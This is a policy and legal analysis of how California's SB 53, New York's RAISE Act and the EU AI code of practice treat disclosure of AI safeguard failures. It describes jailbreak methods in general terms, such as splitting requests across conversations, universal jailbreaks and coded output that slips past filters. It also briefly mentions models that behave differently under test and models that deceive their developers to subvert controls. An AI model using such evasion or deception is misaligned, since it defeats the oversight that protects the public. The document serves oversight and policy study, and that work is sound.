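# Disclosure of residual misuse risk under frontier AI transparency laws

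## What residual misuse risk is and what a law can ask about it

Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, add safeguards to stop people from using those models for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. These safeguards stop only some attempts. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules requiring these developers to report how they assess and reduce large-scale risks. California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union has the AI Act, along with a code of practice for general-purpose AI that developers can sign to show that they comply. All three work largely through disclosure, so their effect depends heavily on whether developers must disclose the risk that remains despite their safeguards.

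That part has become more important. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer in that position can no longer rely on the model being too weak to be dangerous. Its case for release depends on the safeguards, so anyone judging the release needs to know how well they work.

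### The main safeguards

A misuse safeguard is a measure that a developer takes to stop people using a model for harm. Four kinds matter most here, and all four appear among the measures listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025):

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The model learns from examples, so a request that looks unlike the examples may still get an answer.
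- Filters are separate programs that check what the user sends and what the model returns, and block whatever they score as harmful. A developer can make a filter stricter, but it will then block more students, doctors and security researchers who ask similar questions for good reasons.
- With account monitoring, the developer looks for suspicious patterns of use and suspends the accounts behind them. This often happens after the model has already answered, and the user may come back under another name.
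- With restricted access, the developer gives a model, or its riskiest functions, only to customers it has vetted, or widens access in phases. The protection is as good as the vetting, and as the customers' care with their passwords.

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks work for only one question, but a universal jailbreak works across most requests in a harmful domain, such as questions about making a pathogen more dangerous. Developers search for both kinds by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards.

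Filters, monitoring and access limits also depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, can run it without these safeguards.

### What a 95% filter does against repeated attempts

Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. A single attempt gets through with a probability of 0.05. If every attempt is independent of the others, the chance that the filter stops all of *n* attempts is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance that at least one gets through is

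1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 40% for ten attempts, passes 50% at the fourteenth, and reaches about 92% for fifty. Even if the filter stops each request 99% of the time, the chance over fifty attempts is still about 39%.

Real attempts are not independent of one another, as the formula assumes. If the filter always misses one phrasing in twenty and always catches the other nineteen, a user who picks one phrasing at random and sends it fifty times has a 5% chance of success, far below the formula's 92%. A user who picks at random before each of the fifty attempts does have a 92% chance. A user who has read on a forum which phrasing works succeeds on every attempt. In all three cases, the developer can truthfully report that the filter stops 95% of the phrasings in its test.

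Users also differ in skill. If nine in ten never get past the filter and one in ten gets past it half the time, the filter again stops 95% of first attempts. After ten attempts each, only about 10% of users have got through, instead of the 40% expected if every user had the same 5% chance on each attempt. But that 10% includes almost every skilled user, and skilled users are presumably the best able to use the answer.

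The same caution applies to layers of protection. If a second 95% filter fails independently of the first, the pair stops 99.75% of requests, and the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is about 12%. If both filters miss the same requests, the second one adds nothing. A developer that knows which case is closer to the truth has important information that cannot be worked out from the two percentages alone.

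The 92% is the chance that at least one of fifty requests gets past one filter, and the chance of a disaster is much lower. Monitoring may lead the developer to close the account long before the fiftieth attempt. A person building a weapon also needs many correct answers, and then has to do the physical work. The figure does show how a filter that stops most individual requests can still offer weak protection against someone persistent.

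### Residual risk, known limits and adequacy claims

Residual misuse risk is the risk of harmful use that remains once safeguards are in place. It depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often they get past the safeguards, how much the model helps them and how bad the harm would be. A filter's failure rate is one of these inputs, so two developers with identical filters can carry different residual risks if one has a more capable model.

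A safeguard has a known limit when the developer knows of a way it fails or a condition under which nobody has tested it. For example, the developer may have found that a filter misses requests in coded language, or may know, without running any experiment, that the filter has only been tested on English text. Limits that the developer has not noticed fall outside this definition, so a duty to disclose does not cover them unless another duty requires the developer to look for them. Finding them has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

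An adequacy claim is a statement that safeguards are sufficient, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Compare two sentences, both invented, that a developer might publish about the same filter on the same day:

> Our filter gives strong protection against requests for help with biological weapons, and we consider the remaining risk acceptable.

> Our filter stopped 95% of the harmful biology requests in our English-language test; we have not tested it in other languages or against users who rephrase after a refusal.

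Both could be true, but the first gives only the developer's conclusion, without any means of checking it. A reader can use the second to estimate what ten or fifty attempts would achieve, and can see where the calculation might go wrong.

Adequacy claims are still useful, although they are a problem when published alone. A developer that publishes one commits itself to a judgement, and a regulator can later ask what that judgement was based on. The claim also helps readers interpret a list of failures, since most cannot tell whether a 5% failure rate is tolerable for a given model.

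### Five things a law can require

A law on disclosure can require a developer to report any of the following. The examples continue with the imaginary filter.

1. A description of the process: how the developer assesses risk and chooses its safeguards. ("We test our filters before each release, and a committee reviews the results.")
2. A summary of the risk assessment: what the developer concluded about the dangers of this model. ("Without safeguards the model could help a novice; with them, we rate the risk as low.")
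3. The results of safeguard tests: who attacked the safeguards, by what means, and how often they succeeded. ("Testers sent 2,000 harmful requests, and the filter stopped 1,900.")
4. The known limits: where the safeguards fail, and where the developer has not tested them. ("Requests split over several conversations often get through. We have not tested languages other than English.")
5. The reasons for accepting what remains. ("The answers that got through left out essential steps, and we suspend most accounts after a few attempts.")

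A developer can easily satisfy one of these requirements without satisfying the others. It can describe its process completely and accurately even if its filter hardly works, because the description would be the same either way. A California State Assembly committee took a similar view of an early draft of SB 53, writing in its analysis that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

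A summary of the risk assessment comes closer to answering the question, but its writer decides what to leave out, and the test results may be the first thing cut. Results can also mislead without context, such as the fact that no tester behind the 1,900 out of 2,000 figure was allowed a second try. Disclosing known limits provides that context, but a reader who sees only the limits can't tell how often a weakness matters.

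The reasons for accepting the risk are perhaps the hardest to get from a developer, because it has to explain how the evidence supports its decision. If 5% of requests get through, for example, the developer has to explain why it is releasing the model now instead of working until the figure is 1%. It might have a good reason, such as that a stricter filter would have blocked a lot of legitimate medical research. Disclosing that reason lets outsiders see the trade-off and dispute it.

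A law can also specify who receives each of the five. Publication lets independent researchers check a claim, business customers decide whether to add their own protections, and competitors and journalists complain. It also informs attackers. If a developer publishes that "requests split over several conversations often get through", attackers learn a method from the same sentence that warns customers. A regulator can receive such details in confidence, but the public then depends on the regulator to read them, understand them and act.

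The existing rules use both public and confidential disclosure. California and New York require developers to publish reports about the models they release and to send a state office confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Under the EU code, developers send the fullest document, the Safety and Security Model Report, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. A finding that a risk was "disclosed" is therefore of little use unless it also states who received the information.

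### The three instruments

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act closely resemble each other. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York then amended its act to align it more closely with California's, and the two now share definitions of who and what they cover (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers carry most of the duties, including publishing a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a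 transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but only large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments. A system card, the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, may serve as the transparency report.

Both state acts cover only some kinds of misuse. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in a public archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack that the model conducts with no meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step falls outside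 the second kind, though most people would call it misuse. The definition also excludes risk from information that anyone can find in much the same form without an AI model. New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same wording on all these points. A developer could therefore know of serious weaknesses in its safeguards against fraud or harassment and have nothing to report about them under either act, unless the harm could reach that scale in one of the listed ways.

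The European rules start from systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act imposes binding duties on providers of these models. Signing the code is optional, and providers may show compliance in other ways. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the delay gave providers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards.

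New York's act is the last of the three to start. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A week later, its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Congress could still override both states' laws. Federal attempts to override state AI laws had produced no statute by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency. But an outline issued on 19 November by one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, would let state laws stand where they protect the public more than the federal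 rule does.

| Instrument | Coverage | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with group revenue above $500 million | Statute; civil penalties for large developers of up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Statute; civil penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
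| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding duties under the Act; the code is a voluntary way to show compliance | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 |

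## What California and New York require developers to publish

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each require a large frontier developer to publish one framework for all its frontier models and a transparency report on each new model. The developer normally writes the framework before anyone tests a given model, so any weakness it discloses in that model's filter will probably appear in the transparency report.

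### The framework

California's framework duties are in section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. Four of them bear on misuse safeguards:

- Under (a)(2), it describes how it sets and assesses the thresholds that tell it whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. One threshold might be that the model gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon.
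- Under (a)(3), it describes how it applies mitigations, the act's word for measures that reduce risk, based on the results of those assessments. Refusal training and filters belong here.
- Under (a)(4), it describes how it reviews its assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
- Under (a)(5), it describes how it uses third parties to assess both the potential for catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations.

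The last two come closest to covering residual risk, but they only require the developer to describe its approach. A developer can meet (a)(4) by writing that a committee reviews the safeguards before each release, without publishing what the committee concluded about any particular model. Under (a)(5), a developer that uses no outside testers could arguably comply by saying so.

The framework still has some force because the developer must comply with it. A developer that promises to have outside testers attack every filter before release breaks the law if it skips those tests. It must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Since vague promises are hard to break, a cautious lawyer would probably keep the framework's promises general.

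### The transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) requires a developer to publish the report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under (c)(1), every frontier developer must include in it the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

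A developer can supply all of this without mentioning a safeguard. For example, if its model supports forty languages, it has to list them, but it doesn't have to disclose that it tested its filter only in English. It also has to publish a rule against using the model to design weapons, but not how often the model helps people who break the rule.

Large frontier developers have more to report. Under (c)(2), they must add summaries of:

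- (A) the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out on the model under their framework;
- (B) what those assessments found;
- (C) how far outside evaluators took part;
- (D) the other steps they took to do what the framework requires for this model.

Set against the five things a disclosure law can require, the two documents give this result for a large developer:

| What a law can require | Clause in SB 53 | What the developer must publish |
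|---|---|---|
| Description of the process | (a)(2) to (a)(5) | Its general approach to thresholds, safeguards, review and outside testing |
| Summary of the risk assessment | (c)(2)(A) and (B) | A summary for each new frontier model |
| Results of safeguard tests | None by name; possibly (c)(2)(B) | A summary, if the tests form part of the risk assessment |
| Known limits | None | Nothing specific |
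| Reasons for accepting what remains | None | How it reviews adequacy in general, but not why it accepted the risk of this model |

An earlier text of SB 53 went much further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, lists what reports would have contained. Developers would have had to publish the results of "any risk mitigation assessment" they conducted under their safety protocol. If releasing the model would pose a catastrophic risk, they would also have had to give their reasons for releasing it and any limitations in the assessments behind that decision. Together, these requirements would have covered most known limits. For example, a filter's frequent failure to catch split-up requests would have appeared in the results, and a lack of testing outside English would have counted as a limitation.

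The Legislature replaced them with the four summaries. The committee's September analysis of the near-final bill, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes made in response to opponents. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, welcomed the move to summaries. They also argued that specific vulnerabilities need careful handling, quoting advice from the governor's expert group that suppliers who can fix a vulnerability should learn of it before the public. That is a good reason to delay or limit some details, but it doesn't justify letting a report omit the fact that testers beat a safeguard.

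### Whether "results" include safeguard tests

The best argument that SB 53 already requires developers to disclose safeguard results rests on (c)(2)(B), which covers "the results of those assessments". The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk arising from, among other things, the developer's deployment of a model. Users interact with a deployed model while its safeguards are on, so the developer has to estimate how often the safeguards fail in order to assess the risk of deployment. That makes safeguard tests part of the assessment and their outcomes part of its results.

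The wording of the framework clauses supports the opposite reading. Under (a)(3), the developer applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments", so the assessment comes before the safeguard. Clause (a)(4) lists "assessments" and "adequacy of mitigations" as separate things to review. Clause (a)(5) likewise separates the potential for catastrophic risks from the effectiveness of mitigations, and the report clause, (c)(2)(A), covers only the assessment of risks. The drafters had a phrase for safeguard testing and left it out of the report clause. A court could reasonably treat the removal of the July wording as further evidence that they left it out deliberately.

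Two late legislative analyses support the broader reading, but the relevant passages look like leftovers from earlier drafts. The September analysis by the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the report as including mitigation steps and "evaluations of their effectiveness". That sentence is almost identical to one in the committee's July analysis, when the bill did require those evaluations, and the September analysis lists only the four summaries among the bill's provisions. Another California Legislature analysis of the late bill mentions "risk assessments or risk mitigation assessments". It also describes developers reporting whether a model reached any risk thresholds, an item from the July amendments that the act does not include as a separate requirement.

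Lawyers and policy analysts also differ in how they describe the report. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, includes "mitigation measures" in the report's contents, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mentions risk assessments, their results and the role of third-party evaluators, but not mitigations. Even under Latham & Watkins' description, a developer could summarise its measures by naming them, without saying how well they worked.

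The answer depends largely on the developer's own framework, because (c)(2)(A) covers assessments conducted "pursuant to" it. Compare two invented frameworks, from developers that will be called Alder and Birch:

> Alder: We assess each model's capabilities before adding safeguards. If the model crosses a threshold, we add the safeguards listed below, and a committee reviews whether they are adequate.

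> Birch: We assess the risk of each model in the form in which we will release it. As part of the assessment, our staff and outside testers attack the model's safeguards.

Birch has to summarise the results of those attacks in every transparency report. Alder can argue that its assessment ended before it added any safeguards. Alder must still summarise the committee's review as one of the "other steps" under (c)(2)(D), but a sentence recording that the review took place would arguably be enough. Birch has to publish more because it promised a more thorough assessment. Birch could avoid this requirement for later models by rewriting its framework to resemble Alder's, as long as it published the change and a justification.

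A summary can also be very short. "Testers attacked our safeguards, and the results met our criteria for release" is a summary of results, but it gives readers almost no information about how the safeguards fail.

A court might require more from Alder. SB 53 directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which the California Legislature set out in its findings. The Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary to give the government and the public accurate information. A report that leaves out safeguard failures does not give them an accurate picture. If "assessments" could mean either capability tests alone or both capability and safeguard tests, these provisions support the wider meaning.

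Liberal construction can help a court choose between two meanings of a word in the list, but a duty to state known limits would be a new item. Clause (c)(4) makes adding one even harder, because it encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. Even if all of Alder's competitors published their red-teaming results, Alder could cite this clause and decline to publish its own. On balance, Birch probably has to summarise its safeguard tests and Alder probably does not.

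### Misuse that falls outside catastrophic risk

The required framework and risk summaries deal only with catastrophic risk, and the definition leaves out some misuse however much harm it does.

The exclusion for information that is public elsewhere in "a substantially similar form" clearly applies if a jailbroken model recites a page from a published textbook. It is harder to apply if a model collects steps from twenty scientific papers, puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes, because every fact may be public even though no public source contains the plan. The Assembly committee drew much the same contrast when it explained why frontier models are a special concern. The committee said a search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a model can synthesise that information and guide the user. On that view, the exclusion shouldn't cover the assembled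 plan.

The developer makes this judgement first, and others may never see it. After a successful jailbreak, it could decide that the answers contained nothing beyond what textbooks already say, treat the episode as outside the definition, and leave it out of the report. No clause requires it to publish that decision or the reasons for it.

The July text covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly describes the covered risk as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". If a gang uses a jailbroken model to write its attack code, but its members choose each target and approve each step, the attack apparently falls outside the definition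 even if it causes over $1 billion in damage.

The boundary is uncertain because the act does not define "meaningful". Someone who gives a model one instruction and comes back eight hours later may not be meaningfully supervising it, so the definition could cover more attacks as models work alone for longer. The legislative findings also mention AI-enabled hacking as a risk from malicious use, whether or not the model acts alone. But a court is unlikely to let a general finding override a specific definition.

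The July text also counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the act counts only harm from a single incident. An automated fraud that takes $1 billion from 100,000 people in separate transactions might therefore not qualify under the act, even if no human supervises the model.

Expert-level help with weapons is the clearest case of misuse that the definition covers, whether or not a human is in charge. A developer that knows its weapons filter fails therefore knows of a risk the act covers. It can still leave the failure out of its report if, like Alder, it treats safeguard tests as separate from the risk assessment.

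### How New York's act differs

New York's current text comes from S. 8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its report clauses match California's. All frontier developers must publish the same seven basic items, and large developers must also publish the same four summaries, so the argument over what counts as a result applies in New York too. Birch's report would have to include its safeguard tests in both states, and Alder could make the same argument for leaving such tests out.

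New York's framework duty is stricter than California's, at least on paper. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. If Alder writes that a committee reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, it has described an approach. To describe in detail how it handles the review, Alder would presumably have to explain who sits on the committee, what evidence the members see and what would make them refuse a release. If that evidence includes red-teaming results, the framework would have to mention the red-teaming.

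This could also affect the report indirectly, because a developer that describes more testing as part of its assessment has more results to summarise. A developer that publishes one framework for both states would probably write it to New York's standard, so Californians would get the extra detail too. The duty still covers only the developer's methods, so even a very detailed account of how Alder tests its filters would not show whether the filters passed.

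New York's act has no liberal-construction clause and no equivalent of (c)(4). A court there would have less reason to read the report clauses broadly, but a developer couldn't cite a provision that makes fuller disclosure optional. The state office that administers the act can also consider adding reporting requirements by rule.

S. 6953-B, the version of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, 2025), required a large developer to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before releasing a model. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes listed in the bill. It also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amended act requires a developer to describe its safeguards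 and follow its own framework, but does not require the safeguards to meet a particular standard.

The June text also required developers to record the specific tests and results behind their assessments, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years, but did not have to publish them. State officials could demand to see a developer's safety protocol, but the text gave them no such right to the test records. If a developer under investigation claimed that its filter worked well, the state could have looked for the test behind the claim, and the developer would have broken the law if it had thrown the results away. S. 8828 contains no equivalent duty.

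The June text also treated "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident if the failure gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The developer had to report it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency services division within 72 hours. A universal jailbreak that defeated a model's weapons safeguards would probably have qualified, but the text did not define "critical failure", and a developer could have argued that one successful attack was not enough.

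The June text required developers to publish a safety protocol but not a transparency report on each new model. The amendment added the report but removed the only clause in either state's final or near-final texts that would have required developers to report a safeguard failure as such.

### Safeguard failures found after release

A developer often learns the most about its safeguards after release, when many more people attack them. Suppose that a month after launch, an outside researcher shows a developer a universal jailbreak for its weapons filter, with no sign that anyone has used it to cause harm. Does the developer have to report the jailbreak to the state?

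Both acts require developers to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York. They define the term in the same way, and the jailbreak does not appear to fit any of the four categories:

- Unauthorised access to the model's weights, or their alteration or theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The researcher used the model normally and never touched the weights.
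- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once the harm has occurred.
- Loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer counts without any injury, but only if the model subverts the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In an ordinary jailbreak, the user deceives the model, so the deception category does not apply. A possible exception is when a user asks the model to answer in code so that the output filter will not recognise the answer. If the model complies, it is arguably using a deceptive technique to get past its developer's controls. The developer would probably reply that the user designed the deception and the model merely followed instructions. That reply seems stronger, since the category is aimed at models that work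 against their developers, but the wording leaves some room for argument.

Both acts also have a 24-hour rule for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that is not already a critical safety incident does not trigger it.

The limit on reporting harmless incidents was partly deliberate. In its September analysis, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the Legislature had narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". Before that change, access to or theft of the weights was reportable even if nobody was hurt. But the July text had no category for failed safeguards either, so California's legislators, unlike New York's, did not remove a duty to report jailbreaks.

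The transparency report does not fill the gap. A developer publishes it when releasing a new or substantially modified model, and neither law requires an update when new information arrives. If the developer responds to the jailbreak by adjusting a separate filter, it may not have modified the model. The failure might appear in the report on the developer's next model, if the weakness persists and the developer's assessment covers safeguards.

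A developer could close the gap by promising in its framework to disclose serious safeguard failures. The law would then require the developer to keep that promise for as long as the promise stayed in the framework. Without such a promise, the developer can probably keep the researcher's discovery secret in both states until someone gets hurt.

### The least a developer could publish

Suppose Alder, the invented developer that assesses its models before adding safeguards, is a large frontier developer. Its tests show that its new model, without safeguards, could give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Alder adds a filter and hires a contractor to help attack it.

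In testing, an Alder employee gets dangerous answers past the filter by splitting a request over several conversations, and the contractor finds a universal jailbreak. Alder adjusts the filter, which stops the split requests, but the jailbreak still works about one time in five. Alder's committee approves the release anyway, because it expects account monitoring to catch most people who use the jailbreak.

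Alder has already published its framework. Its transparency report could read as follows, with its website and contact details at the top:

> We released this model on 1 March 2027. It supports forty languages, produces text, and is intended for general use. Users may not use it to develop weapons. Under our framework, we assessed whether the model could contribute to catastrophic risks through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or loss of control. The model crossed our threshold for biological weapons and no other threshold. Our staff carried out these assessments without third-party evaluators. We then applied the safeguards our framework requires, and our committee reviewed their adequacy before release.

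The first paragraph covers (c)(1). The second summarises the four items in (c)(2): the assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps Alder took. On Alder's reading, the second paragraph can leave out the contractor, because they attacked the filter and took no part in assessing the model's capabilities.

A reader of the report learns that the model is dangerous without safeguards and that safeguards exist. The report omits both successful attacks, the one-in-five success rate of the remaining jailbreak, and the committee's reliance on monitoring. It records that a review took place, but not whether the committee found the safeguards adequate.

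This report arguably complies, but the Attorney General could claim that the filter tests were part of the assessment after all, or that Alder had to mention the contractor to show the extent of third-party involvement. Both acts also ban materially false or misleading statements, so Alder faces a separate risk if readers take the report's final sentence to mean that the safeguards passed. And if Alder's framework had promised not to release a model with a working universal jailbreak, the release itself would break the law.

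Under Birch's framework, the same facts would require at least one more sentence:

> Testers got past our biological weapons filter twice; we changed the filter and judged the results acceptable for release.

That sentence would be an improvement, because customers and researchers would know the filter had failed and could ask how. But Birch could leave out that one of the attacks still worked and argue that it had nonetheless summarised the results.

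A frontier developer with less than $500 million in group revenue would have to publish even less. For the same model and filter, its report could end after the opening paragraph, before any mention of biological weapons.

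## What the EU code requires developers to report

Suppose Alder releases the same model in Europe with the same filter, which the jailbreak still gets past about one time in five. If Alder has signed the EU code, it must give the AI Office its test results, a description of the filter's limitations, and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly requires any of these disclosures. European readers may still learn little more than Californians do, because the code requires only a high-level summary for the public.

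### Article 55 and the code

The legal duties come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* summarises these duties as evaluating models with state-of-the-art methods, assessing and mitigating the risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. It sets no minimum revenue, so a developer whose revenue is too low to have to provide risk summaries in California may still have to send the AI Office a full report, although the code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail.

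The code supplies the detail that Article 55 leaves open. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. In a Q&A updated in July 2026, the Commission stresses that the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. A signatory that describes its filter's limitations is therefore showing how it complies with Article 55, rather than obeying a separate statute.

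Signing has practical benefits. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) promises to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and says that following it may reduce a fine. In *AI Act* (2025), the law firm UGGC Avocats expected signatories to also enjoy a presumption of compliance, but the guidelines reserve that presumption for developers that follow harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that will eventually replace the code. The chapter's objectives also state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

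### Who has signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and is not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few developers with the most advanced models, so it does not affect every signatory.

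Signatories may leave the code at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the AI Office revises the code, each signatory can also decide whether to sign the new version. A stricter reporting duty would therefore need the developers' agreement, unless the Commission used its power to give a code general validity through its own legislation.

A developer that has not signed the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares these measures with those in the code. It also warns that developers that have not signed may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

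Meta therefore has no express duty to describe its safeguards' limitations. But if it submits a gap analysis and has no equivalent of the code's limitations clause, the analysis will show that gap, and Meta will have to explain why it still complies with the Act. The think tank interface points out that the code is hard for anyone to ignore because it shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act.

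### Which kinds of misuse the code covers

Every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The chapter sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

The EU code covers some misuse that the state laws appear to leave out. Its cyber category includes models that help attackers, for example by significantly lowering the skill they need. If a gang uses a jailbroken model to write code for a large and sophisticated attack, the risk counts even if gang members approve every step. An automated fraud against 100,000 people might count as harmful manipulation, since that category includes deception and personalised targeting on a large scale.

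The chapter does not expressly exclude information that is public elsewhere. But a model that only recites a textbook would hardly make a weapon easier to build, so the developer could probably still exclude that case.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter's examples include child sexual abuse material and threats to economic security. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The risk from a weakness in a safeguard against everyday harassment would probably not meet these criteria.

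### From the filter to the decision to release

"Safety mitigations" is the code's term for safeguards such as filters, refusal training, monitoring and staged access. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, but sets no maximum failure rate. How robust they must be depends on the danger, so a filter that fails one time in five might be good enough for a model that adds little to a textbook but far too weak for one that gives expert-level help.

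Under the code, Alder cannot argue, as it could in California, that its risk assessment ended before it added any safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires a signatory's model evaluations to assess how well the safety mitigations work, including against jailbreaking. The more the release decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thorough the testing must be. Alder's committee relied on the filter and account monitoring, so Alder has to test both.

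Alder therefore can't keep its list of known limits short by not looking for them. Under the same appendix, it must also consider whether anyone has already got around its safeguards and how likely those safeguards are to become less effective.

Measure 3.4 then requires Alder to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Alder can choose the format, and the chapter allows a qualitative score such as "moderate". Alder could give its model that score without revealing anything about the jailbreak.

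Measure 4.1 is more demanding. Alder must use the criteria in its framework to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment and the possibility that people will circumvent the mitigations.

For example, suppose each attempt with Alder's jailbreak succeeds one time in five, independently of the others. If monitoring closes the account after three attempts, the user has a 49% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. If the account is closed after ten attempts, the chance is 89%. Alder might accept the 49% risk because building a weapon takes many correct answers and a lot of laboratory work.

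But attackers may improve the jailbreak. To leave a margin, Alder could assume that each attempt succeeds two times in five, which raises the chance of at least one success in three attempts to 78%. It would then release the model only if it could also accept that figure. The code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify its size, so another developer could defend a smaller one.

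Under Measure 4.2, Alder may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires it to give its reasons in the Model Report:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margin;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how it made the decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it.

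For Alder, the conditions might be that the jailbreak starts to work more than two times in five, or that monitoring regularly takes more than three attempts to close an account. The AI Office can use these figures to compare the justification with what happens after release.

Under "marginal risk" clauses, a developer can argue that its model adds little danger because competing models already pose much the same risk. The German magazine article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting that developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

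### The duty to describe limitations

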